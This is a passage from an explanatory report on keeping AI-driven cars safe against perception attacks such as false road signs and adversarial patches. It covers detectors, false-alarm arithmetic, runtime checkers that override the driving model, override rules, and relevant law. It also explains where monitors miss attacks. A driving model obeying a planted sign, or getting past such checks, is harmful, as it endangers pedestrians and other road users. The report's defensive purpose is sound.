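z = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose the camera gives 60 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and radar gives 40 metres with a typical error of half a metre. Then z is about 6.6, far too large to be an ordinary measurement error. Radar could have revealed many of the false distances in the openpilot simulations in the same way. If the distance is all the car needs to know, it may be safer to brake at once than to ask.

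Even with the alarm set at z = 4, a car making ten independent comparisons a second would raise a false alarm about every 26 minutes. This assumes normally distributed errors, which would exceed that threshold by chance about once in 16,000 comparisons. Reflections and blocked views can cause more false alarms in real sensors.

Comparing the camera with the lidar fails when an attack changes the meaning of a scene. In the CHAI robot test, for example, both sensors could have shown the same obstacle. The car would instead need to compare its planned path with the obstacles the lidar detects. A map can help with permanent signs, because a missing stop sign at a mapped junction is a good reason to slow down or call for a person. It is much less useful for temporary closures, because it may not show either a genuine closure sign or a false one.

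### NutVLM and detectors trained on attacks

A detector can also look for signs of an attack in the camera image. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for driving VLMs that divides the image into blocks, tries to reconstruct each one, and measures the errors, which tend to be larger for unfamiliar patterns. If the errors cluster in one place, the detector classifies the image as containing a patch and covers that area in grey. If they are spread out, it classifies the image as noisy and adds words to the VLM's prompt to steer the model back towards the scene. In either case, the VLM then answers as usual and the system doesn't call a person.

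The detector was right 71.9% of the time on driving images altered by the CAD attack, compared with 48.4% for an earlier version. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 73.9%. It scored higher on two general image collections, where it flagged about 86% of images as attacked. Those collections consist of attacked images, and the F1 scores are consistent with a test that included no clean images, so the 86% is evidence of how many attacks the detector catches, not how often it raises false alarms.

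The repairs had smaller effects. Under the strongest noise, the combined score of the driving model Dolphins rose from 40.86 to 41.74. With no attack, it rose about twice as much, from 45.03 to 46.83, so part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with defence. On questions about traffic lights under the strongest attack, NutVLM lowered the score from 59.03 to 54.77. It helped more against patches on traffic signs, raising the average score from 52.48 to 56.31. The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% is the sum of 3.83 points for patches and 1.06 points for noise, although the two were scored by different methods.

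NutVLM processed 0.44 frames a second, or one every 2.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time. Most of the delay came from the VLM, which ran at 0.46 frames a second without the prompt correction. Peng and colleagues tested question answering with cameras alone, not closed-loop driving. They also did not use attacks designed to evade NutVLM. An attack that uses ordinary printed words on a sign may be hard for NutVLM to detect, because the sign need not look unusual.

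A manufacturer could use such a detector to call a person instead of repairing the image. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of its alarms are real.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, where an encounter is any sign, signal or obstacle that the car has to interpret. A detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal encounters, which is far better than NutVLM's results on driving images. In ten million encounters there would be

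- 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95
- 9,999,900 normal encounters, which cause 99,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about one in 1,050. In general, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = dr / (dr + g(1 − r))

where r is the share of encounters that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and g is the share of normal encounters that set it off. Because r is so small, catching the last 5% of attacks would make almost no difference to this figure. Cutting g by a factor of ten would make an alarm almost ten times as likely to be real.

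A driver with 100 encounters a day would get about one false alarm a day and a real one roughly every three years. By then the driver would probably have learned to dismiss the alarm or switched it off. If drivers responded to only one alarm in ten, they would respond to fewer than 10% of attacks, even with a detector that caught 95% of them.

Remote assistants would have the same problem on a larger scale. Waymo's fleet drives about 400 miles a minute. If it had ten encounters a mile, the detector would raise 40 false alarms a minute. If each took 30 seconds to check, this would occupy 20 of the roughly 70 assistants on duty full-time. The assumed attack rate is probably much too high for today's roads. If only one encounter in ten million were an attack, about one alarm in 105,000 would be real, and the assistants would still have about 40 false alarms a minute to check.

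A second check can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose the car calls a person only if a second detector, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, also raises an alarm. Together the detectors catch about 90% of attacks (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. About one alarm in 12 is then real. The driver gets a false alarm about once every 100 days, and Waymo's assistants get one every two and a half minutes.

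The improvement depends on the two detectors raising false alarms independently. If both use the same camera image, the same odd shadow may set off both. If the second detector confirms half of the first one's false alarms and all of its correct ones, about one alarm in 530 is real, which is hardly better than with one detector. The second check must also be able to detect the attack. A lidar check could confirm that the car has missed a pedestrian, but requiring lidar to confirm every alarm would suppress correct warnings about false signs.

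The car can use the probability of an attack as p in the cost rule. After a single alarm, p is about 0.095%. With the costs in the earlier example, that is just below the level at which the car should even slow down. After two independent alarms, p is about 8%, which is enough to justify stopping. If the possible harm were ten times as large, a single alarm would justify asking a person, even though that person would find nothing wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

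## Which oversight design puts people where they can help?

If almost every alarm is false, a person can't be the first to respond to each one. Software has to handle urgent cases, and people should get the cases where they have time to look and can judge something the software can't. The simplest way to divide the work is by how much time there is before someone could get hurt.

| Time available | Who or what acts | Action | Main weakness |
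|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a second | An independent channel | Brakes, or rejects an unsafe command | Detects only physical danger |
| Several seconds | The car, and a driver who is ready | Slows and warns, then hands over or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | Needs a trigger, and stopping can be dangerous too |
| Minutes | A remote assistant | Works out what the scene means while the car is stopped or slow | Depends on a request and on what the sensors captured |
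| Hours and days | Reviewers, engineers and road authorities | Remove a hostile sign, warn the fleet and correct the model | Too late for the first car |

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole arrangement. Aircraft have used some of its parts for decades, and other parts are research prototypes. The argument for combining them therefore depends mainly on how much time people need.

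### A simple checker that can take control

Engineers can let a complex controller drive without proving that it is safe, as long as something simpler can take over in time. They call this runtime assurance. The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, adds three parts to the complex controller:

1. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a safety limit.
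2. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response.
3. A switch gives the backup control when the monitor detects a threat.

Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a preset roll and pull as its backup response. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

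The backup only has to keep the vehicle safe, not drive as well as the complex controller, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A VLM can handle more situations than the backup, but it keeps control only while the monitor allows it.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the driving model could keep control while

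d > vρ + v²/(2b) + e

where d is the measured distance, v is the speed, ρ is the delay before the brakes work, b is the braking rate and e is the largest error in the distance. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 7 m/s² and an error of one metre, the limit is 19 metres. At that point the backup brakes, whatever the model recommends.

Moving traffic requires a more general check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position the car could reach in the near future. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over.

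The proof shows that the car won't hit the obstacle if the measured distance is accurate to within e and the brakes perform as assumed. If an attacker has fooled the camera that measures the distance, the same calculation gives a wrong answer that looks just as certain. This is why, in the openpilot distance attack, automatic braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor but few when it relied on the false data. The classical safety stack that NVIDIA runs beside its end-to-end model could provide the same protection, but only with sensors the attack doesn't affect. Researchers have fooled lidar too, so an independent sensor isn't immune, but the attacker then has to fool both sensors at the same time and in a consistent way.

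Steering needs its own check, because brakes alone won't keep a car in its lane. The checker could compare the planned path with the lane's position on a map and with the road edges that lidar detects. Limiting how sharply the car steers isn't enough, because even a comfortable manoeuvre can take it out of its lane. UN Regulation 157 sets a target of no more than 1 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration when automated cars change lanes, and in the earlier worked example that acceleration took the car over the line in 1.3 seconds.

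### False signs that break no physical limit

A false sign can send a car somewhere it shouldn't go without bringing it near an obstacle. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that existing runtime checks work on distances and speeds, and that their designers did not intend them to detect a misunderstood direction or an invented object. Newer monitors check other things:

- *Causal Scene Narration* applies the Simplex switch to meaning. Its monitor checks whether the car is going in a direction consistent with its instructions and whether it is still making progress.
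- *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command would still let the car complete its journey, pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.
- *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a VLA's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in its own written reasoning.

Judging by how each check works, they would respond to three false signs as follows:

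| Check | "Proceed", with a pedestrian ahead | "Road closed", diverting the car down an empty street | "Stop", in a live lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacles | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Direction and progress | Misses it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Journey still possible | Misses it | Catches it only if the street is restricted or the journey fails | May catch it after a delay |
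| Path matches reasoning | Misses it if the reasoning accepts the sign | The same | The same |

A genuine diversion also takes a car off its route, so the direction check can't separate true signs from false ones. It is better used to slow the car and call a person than to apply the brakes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) combines several checks, including comparing camera data with lidar data and testing each trajectory against rules, but it also uses a VLM to interpret the scene and choose a recovery manoeuvre. If that VLM reads the same false sign, it may choose the wrong manoeuvre.

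Developers could also add a simple rule that a sign the car can't verify may make it more cautious but never less. "Road closed" could make the car slow down and request help, but "Proceed" could not cancel its duty to give way. This would block the most dangerous CHAI-style signs even if the model followed them, provided that the rule is enforced outside the model. However, the car would need a person's confirmation when a road worker holds up a genuine "Go" board, and an attacker could still make cars stop.

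### Slowing down before handing over

Slowing down is often the best response to a doubtful scene because it gives everyone more time. If a possible hazard is 60 metres ahead, a car at a steady 50 km/h reaches it in 4.3 seconds. If the car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², to 20 km/h and then holds that speed, it reaches the hazard in 8.7 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to start braking would need about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 16 metres from 20 km/h.

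If a car has a driver, it can use those seconds to warn them. It should keep braking or steering until the driver has taken control, and a hand on the wheel isn't enough to show that they understand the situation. Before the car hands over, the driver-monitoring camera should confirm that the driver has been looking at the road for the last few seconds, and the driver should make a deliberate input, such as pressing the brake. Even these checks don't prove that the driver understands, since drivers in Victor's test-track study crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

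If the driver isn't ready, the car should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The simplest is to stop in the lane, but this is often a poor option. Under Regulation 157, a car that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder, but may do so only if this reduces the risk. The same ability would be useful in a robotaxi.

### What to show the person

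A supervising driver has no time to study a screen and can use little more than a sound from the direction of the hazard and an outline on the windscreen around the disputed object. A remote assistant has more time, so the display can do more to prevent a wrong answer.

A display of the car's interpretation of its surroundings could mislead a remote assistant, because it shows what the software has concluded rather than what the sensors measured. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar problem in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

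The assistant's screen should therefore show:

- Unprocessed video from more than one camera, including the last ten seconds before the request.
- Lidar and radar returns as a separate picture, so that the assistant can see a solid object even if the camera software has missed it.
- An enlarged view of the disputed object, with enough of its surroundings to show whether a sign is on a proper post or taped to a lamp post.
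- The car's planned path, with markers for where it would be each second.
- Which checks disagree, and whether other cars have had trouble at the same place.

The wording of the question also matters. The assistant can challenge the sign if asked "Is this road closed?", but "Which way round the closure?" presents the closure as fact. The assistant should see the model's explanation only after answering, since a fluent account could influence their judgement. If the attacker has altered the camera data inside the car, the video may also be misleading, and the lidar picture is better evidence.

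### Who may override whom

When a person and the software disagree, the car needs rules that its developers have settled in advance. The following are one reasonable set:

| Conflict | Who prevails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model's plan leads into an obstacle that lidar or radar detects | The checker | There is no time to ask |
| The driver brakes, but the model would drive on | The driver | They may have seen something the sensors missed, and a needless stop usually costs less |
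| The driver steers while the automatic brakes are on | The driver steers and the brakes slow the car, as far as grip allows | Each can correct something that the other can't |
| The driver accelerates towards a detected person or vehicle | The checker at first, then the driver at walking pace after a deliberate second press | The press may be a slip, but the obstacle may be a phantom |
| A remote assistant draws a path through an obstacle | The car refuses | The car's sensors are more current than the assistant's video |
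| A remote assistant rejects a sign, and the path is clear | The assistant | People judge meaning better |
| A remote assistant's answer would release the car from a duty to stop | Nobody until a second assistant agrees | One wrong answer could put people in danger |
| A remote assistant orders a stop | The assistant, but the car chooses where | Stopping at once could block a railway line |
| A police officer contradicts the car's plan | The officer, once a remote assistant confirms it, unless this would cause a collision | A false uniform or sign could imitate the order |
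| Someone orders the whole fleet to stop or ignore a sign | Two authorised people acting together | One stolen account shouldn't control every car |

The hardest case is a driver who presses the accelerator towards something the car has detected. Drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, so the car could kill someone if it obeys at once. But if it refuses completely, a phantom obstacle could leave the driver trapped on a railway crossing. One compromise is to let the driver move at 5 km/h after a second press. At that speed, a driver who takes a second to react can still stop in about 1.5 metres, and the car can travel ten metres to clear the tracks in about seven seconds.

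The rule about a second assistant would have applied when a Waymo car in Austin sent a query about a school bus. If assistants were wrong 2% of the time and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong 0.04% of the time. But because they would see the same video, the real improvement would be smaller.

Elish explains that in what Airbus calls Normal Law, the computer overrides any pilot command that would take the aircraft outside safe flying conditions. In Alternate Law, which applies when parts of the system can't work properly, the pilots have primary control without those protections. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft switched to Alternate Law. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

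The crew received more authority just as their instruments became least reliable. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. To avoid these problems, a car that detects a sensor conflict should slow down before handing over control, keep automatic emergency braking active afterwards, and make it obvious who is steering.

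### Removing the sign and warning the fleet

People can help most after the first incident, when they have hours instead of seconds. A reviewer can replay the scene, compare it with the previous day's images and call the road authority. If a road sign caused the incident, this review can keep later cars from encountering it, though it comes too late for the first car, which had to rely on its brakes or luck.

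If two robotaxis pass a junction every minute and a review takes half an hour, 60 more cars will pass before anyone confirms an attack. Software can impose a temporary speed limit sooner by combining weak signals from several cars. Suppose a detector flags a particular false sign 70% of the time and a normal scene 1% of the time. If three of five successive cars flag the same place, the fleet slows down there and calls a reviewer. Five cars would trigger this rule 84% of the time at the false sign, within about two and a half minutes, but only about once in 100,000 at a normal scene. An odd shadow could fool all five cars, though, so a person should confirm the result before the restriction becomes permanent.

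Comparing a fleet's routes from day to day can also reveal an attack that no car has flagged. If every car went straight through a junction yesterday and they all turn there today, a reviewer can check the city's list of road closures to see whether the road ahead is really closed. This is one of the few checks that would catch a convincing false closure sign, because it doesn't depend on the model reporting low confidence.

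Once reviewers confirm an attack, they should tell the fleet to disregard the sign and ask the road authority to remove it. Engineers can then add the recordings to the model's training and test data. They need to test new variations of the sign, because a model that has learned to ignore one sign may still obey another with different colours. A fix could also make the model ignore genuine signs, so engineers have to check for that before sending an update.

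### The costs of a cautious car

Every extra check can stop the car for no reason. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so if the independent brake came on needlessly once every 10,000 miles, the fleet would make 400 unnecessary hard stops a week.

A hard stop is dangerous if another car is close behind. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² and the other driver brakes equally hard, they collide at about 35 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the other driver can stop with room to spare by braking at 7 m/s². A checker should therefore intervene early and gently when it has time, and brake hard only for a danger that is close and well supported by sensor data.

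Elish describes a pattern of drivers rear-ending Google's self-driving test cars between 2015 and 2017. She suggests that the cars may have been slower or more cautious than the drivers expected. The drivers behind may have been legally at fault, but a manufacturer that considers only legal fault would overlook how its own design may have contributed to the crashes.

Stopped cars can also block ambulances and fire engines. UNECE's rules for automated lane keeping require the car to respond to emergency vehicles, and allow it to leave its lane to clear a path where traffic rules or common practice call for it. A robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant needs the same ability. It could keep a very slow "move aside" function that uses lidar and radar without the VLM, and a way for emergency workers to speak to an operator. Fleet operators should also route other cars around a disputed scene so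 that they don't get stuck at the same junction.

### One false sign at a crossing

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 km/h towards a marked crossing with no traffic lights. Someone has taped a sign reading "Proceed" to a lamp post, in colours chosen to mislead similar models. A pedestrian is already crossing, but the VLM recommends driving on.

With the same assumptions as before, the checker must brake when the car is 8.5 metres from the pedestrian. If the car starts 25 metres away, it reaches that point after two seconds and stops 1.5 seconds later, about a metre short of the pedestrian, without anyone having to notice the sign. A checker designed for gentle braking would start at 15 metres, which is more comfortable, but it would also take control more often when the model was only going to brake a little late.

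The check is harder if the pedestrian is still at the kerb. Suppose they step out two metres from the car's path when the car is seven metres away. At 5 km/h they reach the path after 1.44 seconds, while the back of a 4.5-metre car clears the crossing after 1.38 seconds. A checker that considers only collisions would let the car through, with 0.06 seconds to spare. The car needs 7.5 metres to stop, so it can no longer give way. The rule has to apply sooner, for example by treating anyone beside a mapped crossing as if they had already stepped out.

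The car stays where it is while the pedestrian crosses, even though the VLM's recommendation is still to drive on. In a Level 2 car, the driver might have braked already. If they hadn't, the car would warn them and hand over control only if they were ready. A robotaxi has no driver, so it puts on its hazard lights and sends a request because the VLM's output conflicts with the checker's.

Over the next minute, a remote assistant sees the lidar outline of the pedestrian, the planned path running through it, and an enlarged view of the sign. They mark the sign as untrusted. The car checks that the crossing is clear and moves off slowly.

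Over the rest of the day, more cars brake at the same place, so the fleet automatically slows down there. A reviewer confirms that the sign is false, a colleague approves an instruction to ignore it, and the city removes it. Engineers use the recordings to test the next version of the model.

Now suppose the sign reads "Road closed, turn left" and the street on the left is empty, so nothing triggers the checker to brake. The route check may slow the car and prompt a request, and the assistant may notice the tape. If neither happens, the car takes the diversion, and the operator can detect the attack only by noticing that the whole fleet has changed its route. That is slow, but on an empty street the delay may do no harm. If the street leads to a construction site, the same delay could be fatal unless lidar detects the danger.

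### Testing with people who don't expect an attack

Testing each part separately won't show whether the parts work together. Elish makes this criticism of aircraft certification, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, although that interaction may cause an accident.

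A better trial would run as follows:

1. Recruit ordinary owners, or remote assistants who already do the job. Tell them that the study may include unexpected events, but not that it is about attacks.
2. Give drivers at least half an hour of uneventful driving, and preferably several sessions over a few weeks.
3. Stage one surprise attack per person in a closed-loop simulator, or on a test track with soft targets. A second attack would no longer be a surprise.
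4. Assign people at random to cars with and without the independent checker, and run the same scenes with nobody intervening. This shows what the person and the checker each contribute.
5. Mix in genuine closures and harmless odd signs, to measure needless stops.
6. Count everyone who faced the attack, including those who never reacted.

The main outcome should be whether the car hit something or failed to give way. Researchers should also record when the person noticed, when they acted, how close the car came to a collision, and whether a following car would have hit it. Trust ratings are useful background but can't replace these outcomes.

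The trial would need more people than most of the driving experiments so far. If the share of attacks ending in a crash fell from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 60 people faced an attack and none crashed, the true crash rate could still be as high as 5%.

To test remote assistants, an operator could insert recorded attacks into ordinary shifts, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The attackers in all these trials should know how the defences work and be free to adapt, because otherwise a checker might be tested only against attacks its designers had in mind.

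### What the law requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cybersecurity in the countries that apply it, including EU countries. A manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them, and monitor vehicles after sale. It must respond to threats within a "reasonable timeframe", keep data that investigators can use, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. These duties are a good legal basis for oversight work that takes hours and days.

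The regulation is less clear about false signs. It defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of threats doesn't mention misleading signs or adversarial patches. The closest entry is interference with the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the listed remedy, preventing unauthorised access, gives no protection against a sign on a lamp post. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could reasonably expect them to include perception attacks. Elsewhere, the regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, which supports using an independent channel but doesn't require one.

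Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware that people tend to rely on it too much. However, the Act largely exempts vehicles covered by EU vehicle approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Commission must still take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws.

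The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a watchful driver to pass the Act's self-driving test. If an authorised car asks its user to take over, it must give them enough time, keep driving safely while they prepare, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond.

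The Act also deals with people who deceive cars. Under UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, someone who deliberately creates a danger on the road can face up to 14 years in prison if the danger makes an authorised automated vehicle break a traffic law and kill or seriously injure someone. The offence, which doesn't extend to Scotland, might deter some attackers, but it won't help a car that has already read a deceptive sign.

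In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader regulation, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Regulators could require the safety case to include evidence from tests that use surprise attacks on the whole system.

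### When supervision only moves the blame

A person can be legally responsible for a car without having much control over it. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation instead.

Her main example from driving is the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber had relied on one employee to make up for the car's lack of emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

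The employee wasn't blameless, and Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and leaves out the people who designed the operator's job. At Uber, those people had more time and more ways to prevent the accident.

Perception attacks could produce the same result more often. UNECE writes in the introduction to its rules for Level 2 systems that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". If a patch sends the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, the driver is still responsible but has almost no chance to prevent it. A remote assistant with 30 seconds, a leading question and one poor camera view is in a similar position. Adding such a person gives the company someone to blame but improves safety very little.

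The British approach reduces this problem for authorised vehicles. UK Parliament provides that the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives itself until the time allowed for responding to a takeover request has run out. If the system fails without issuing a request, that protection remains. It doesn't cover the driver of a Level 2 car, who must still supervise and can be blamed for an attack that no driver could have stopped.
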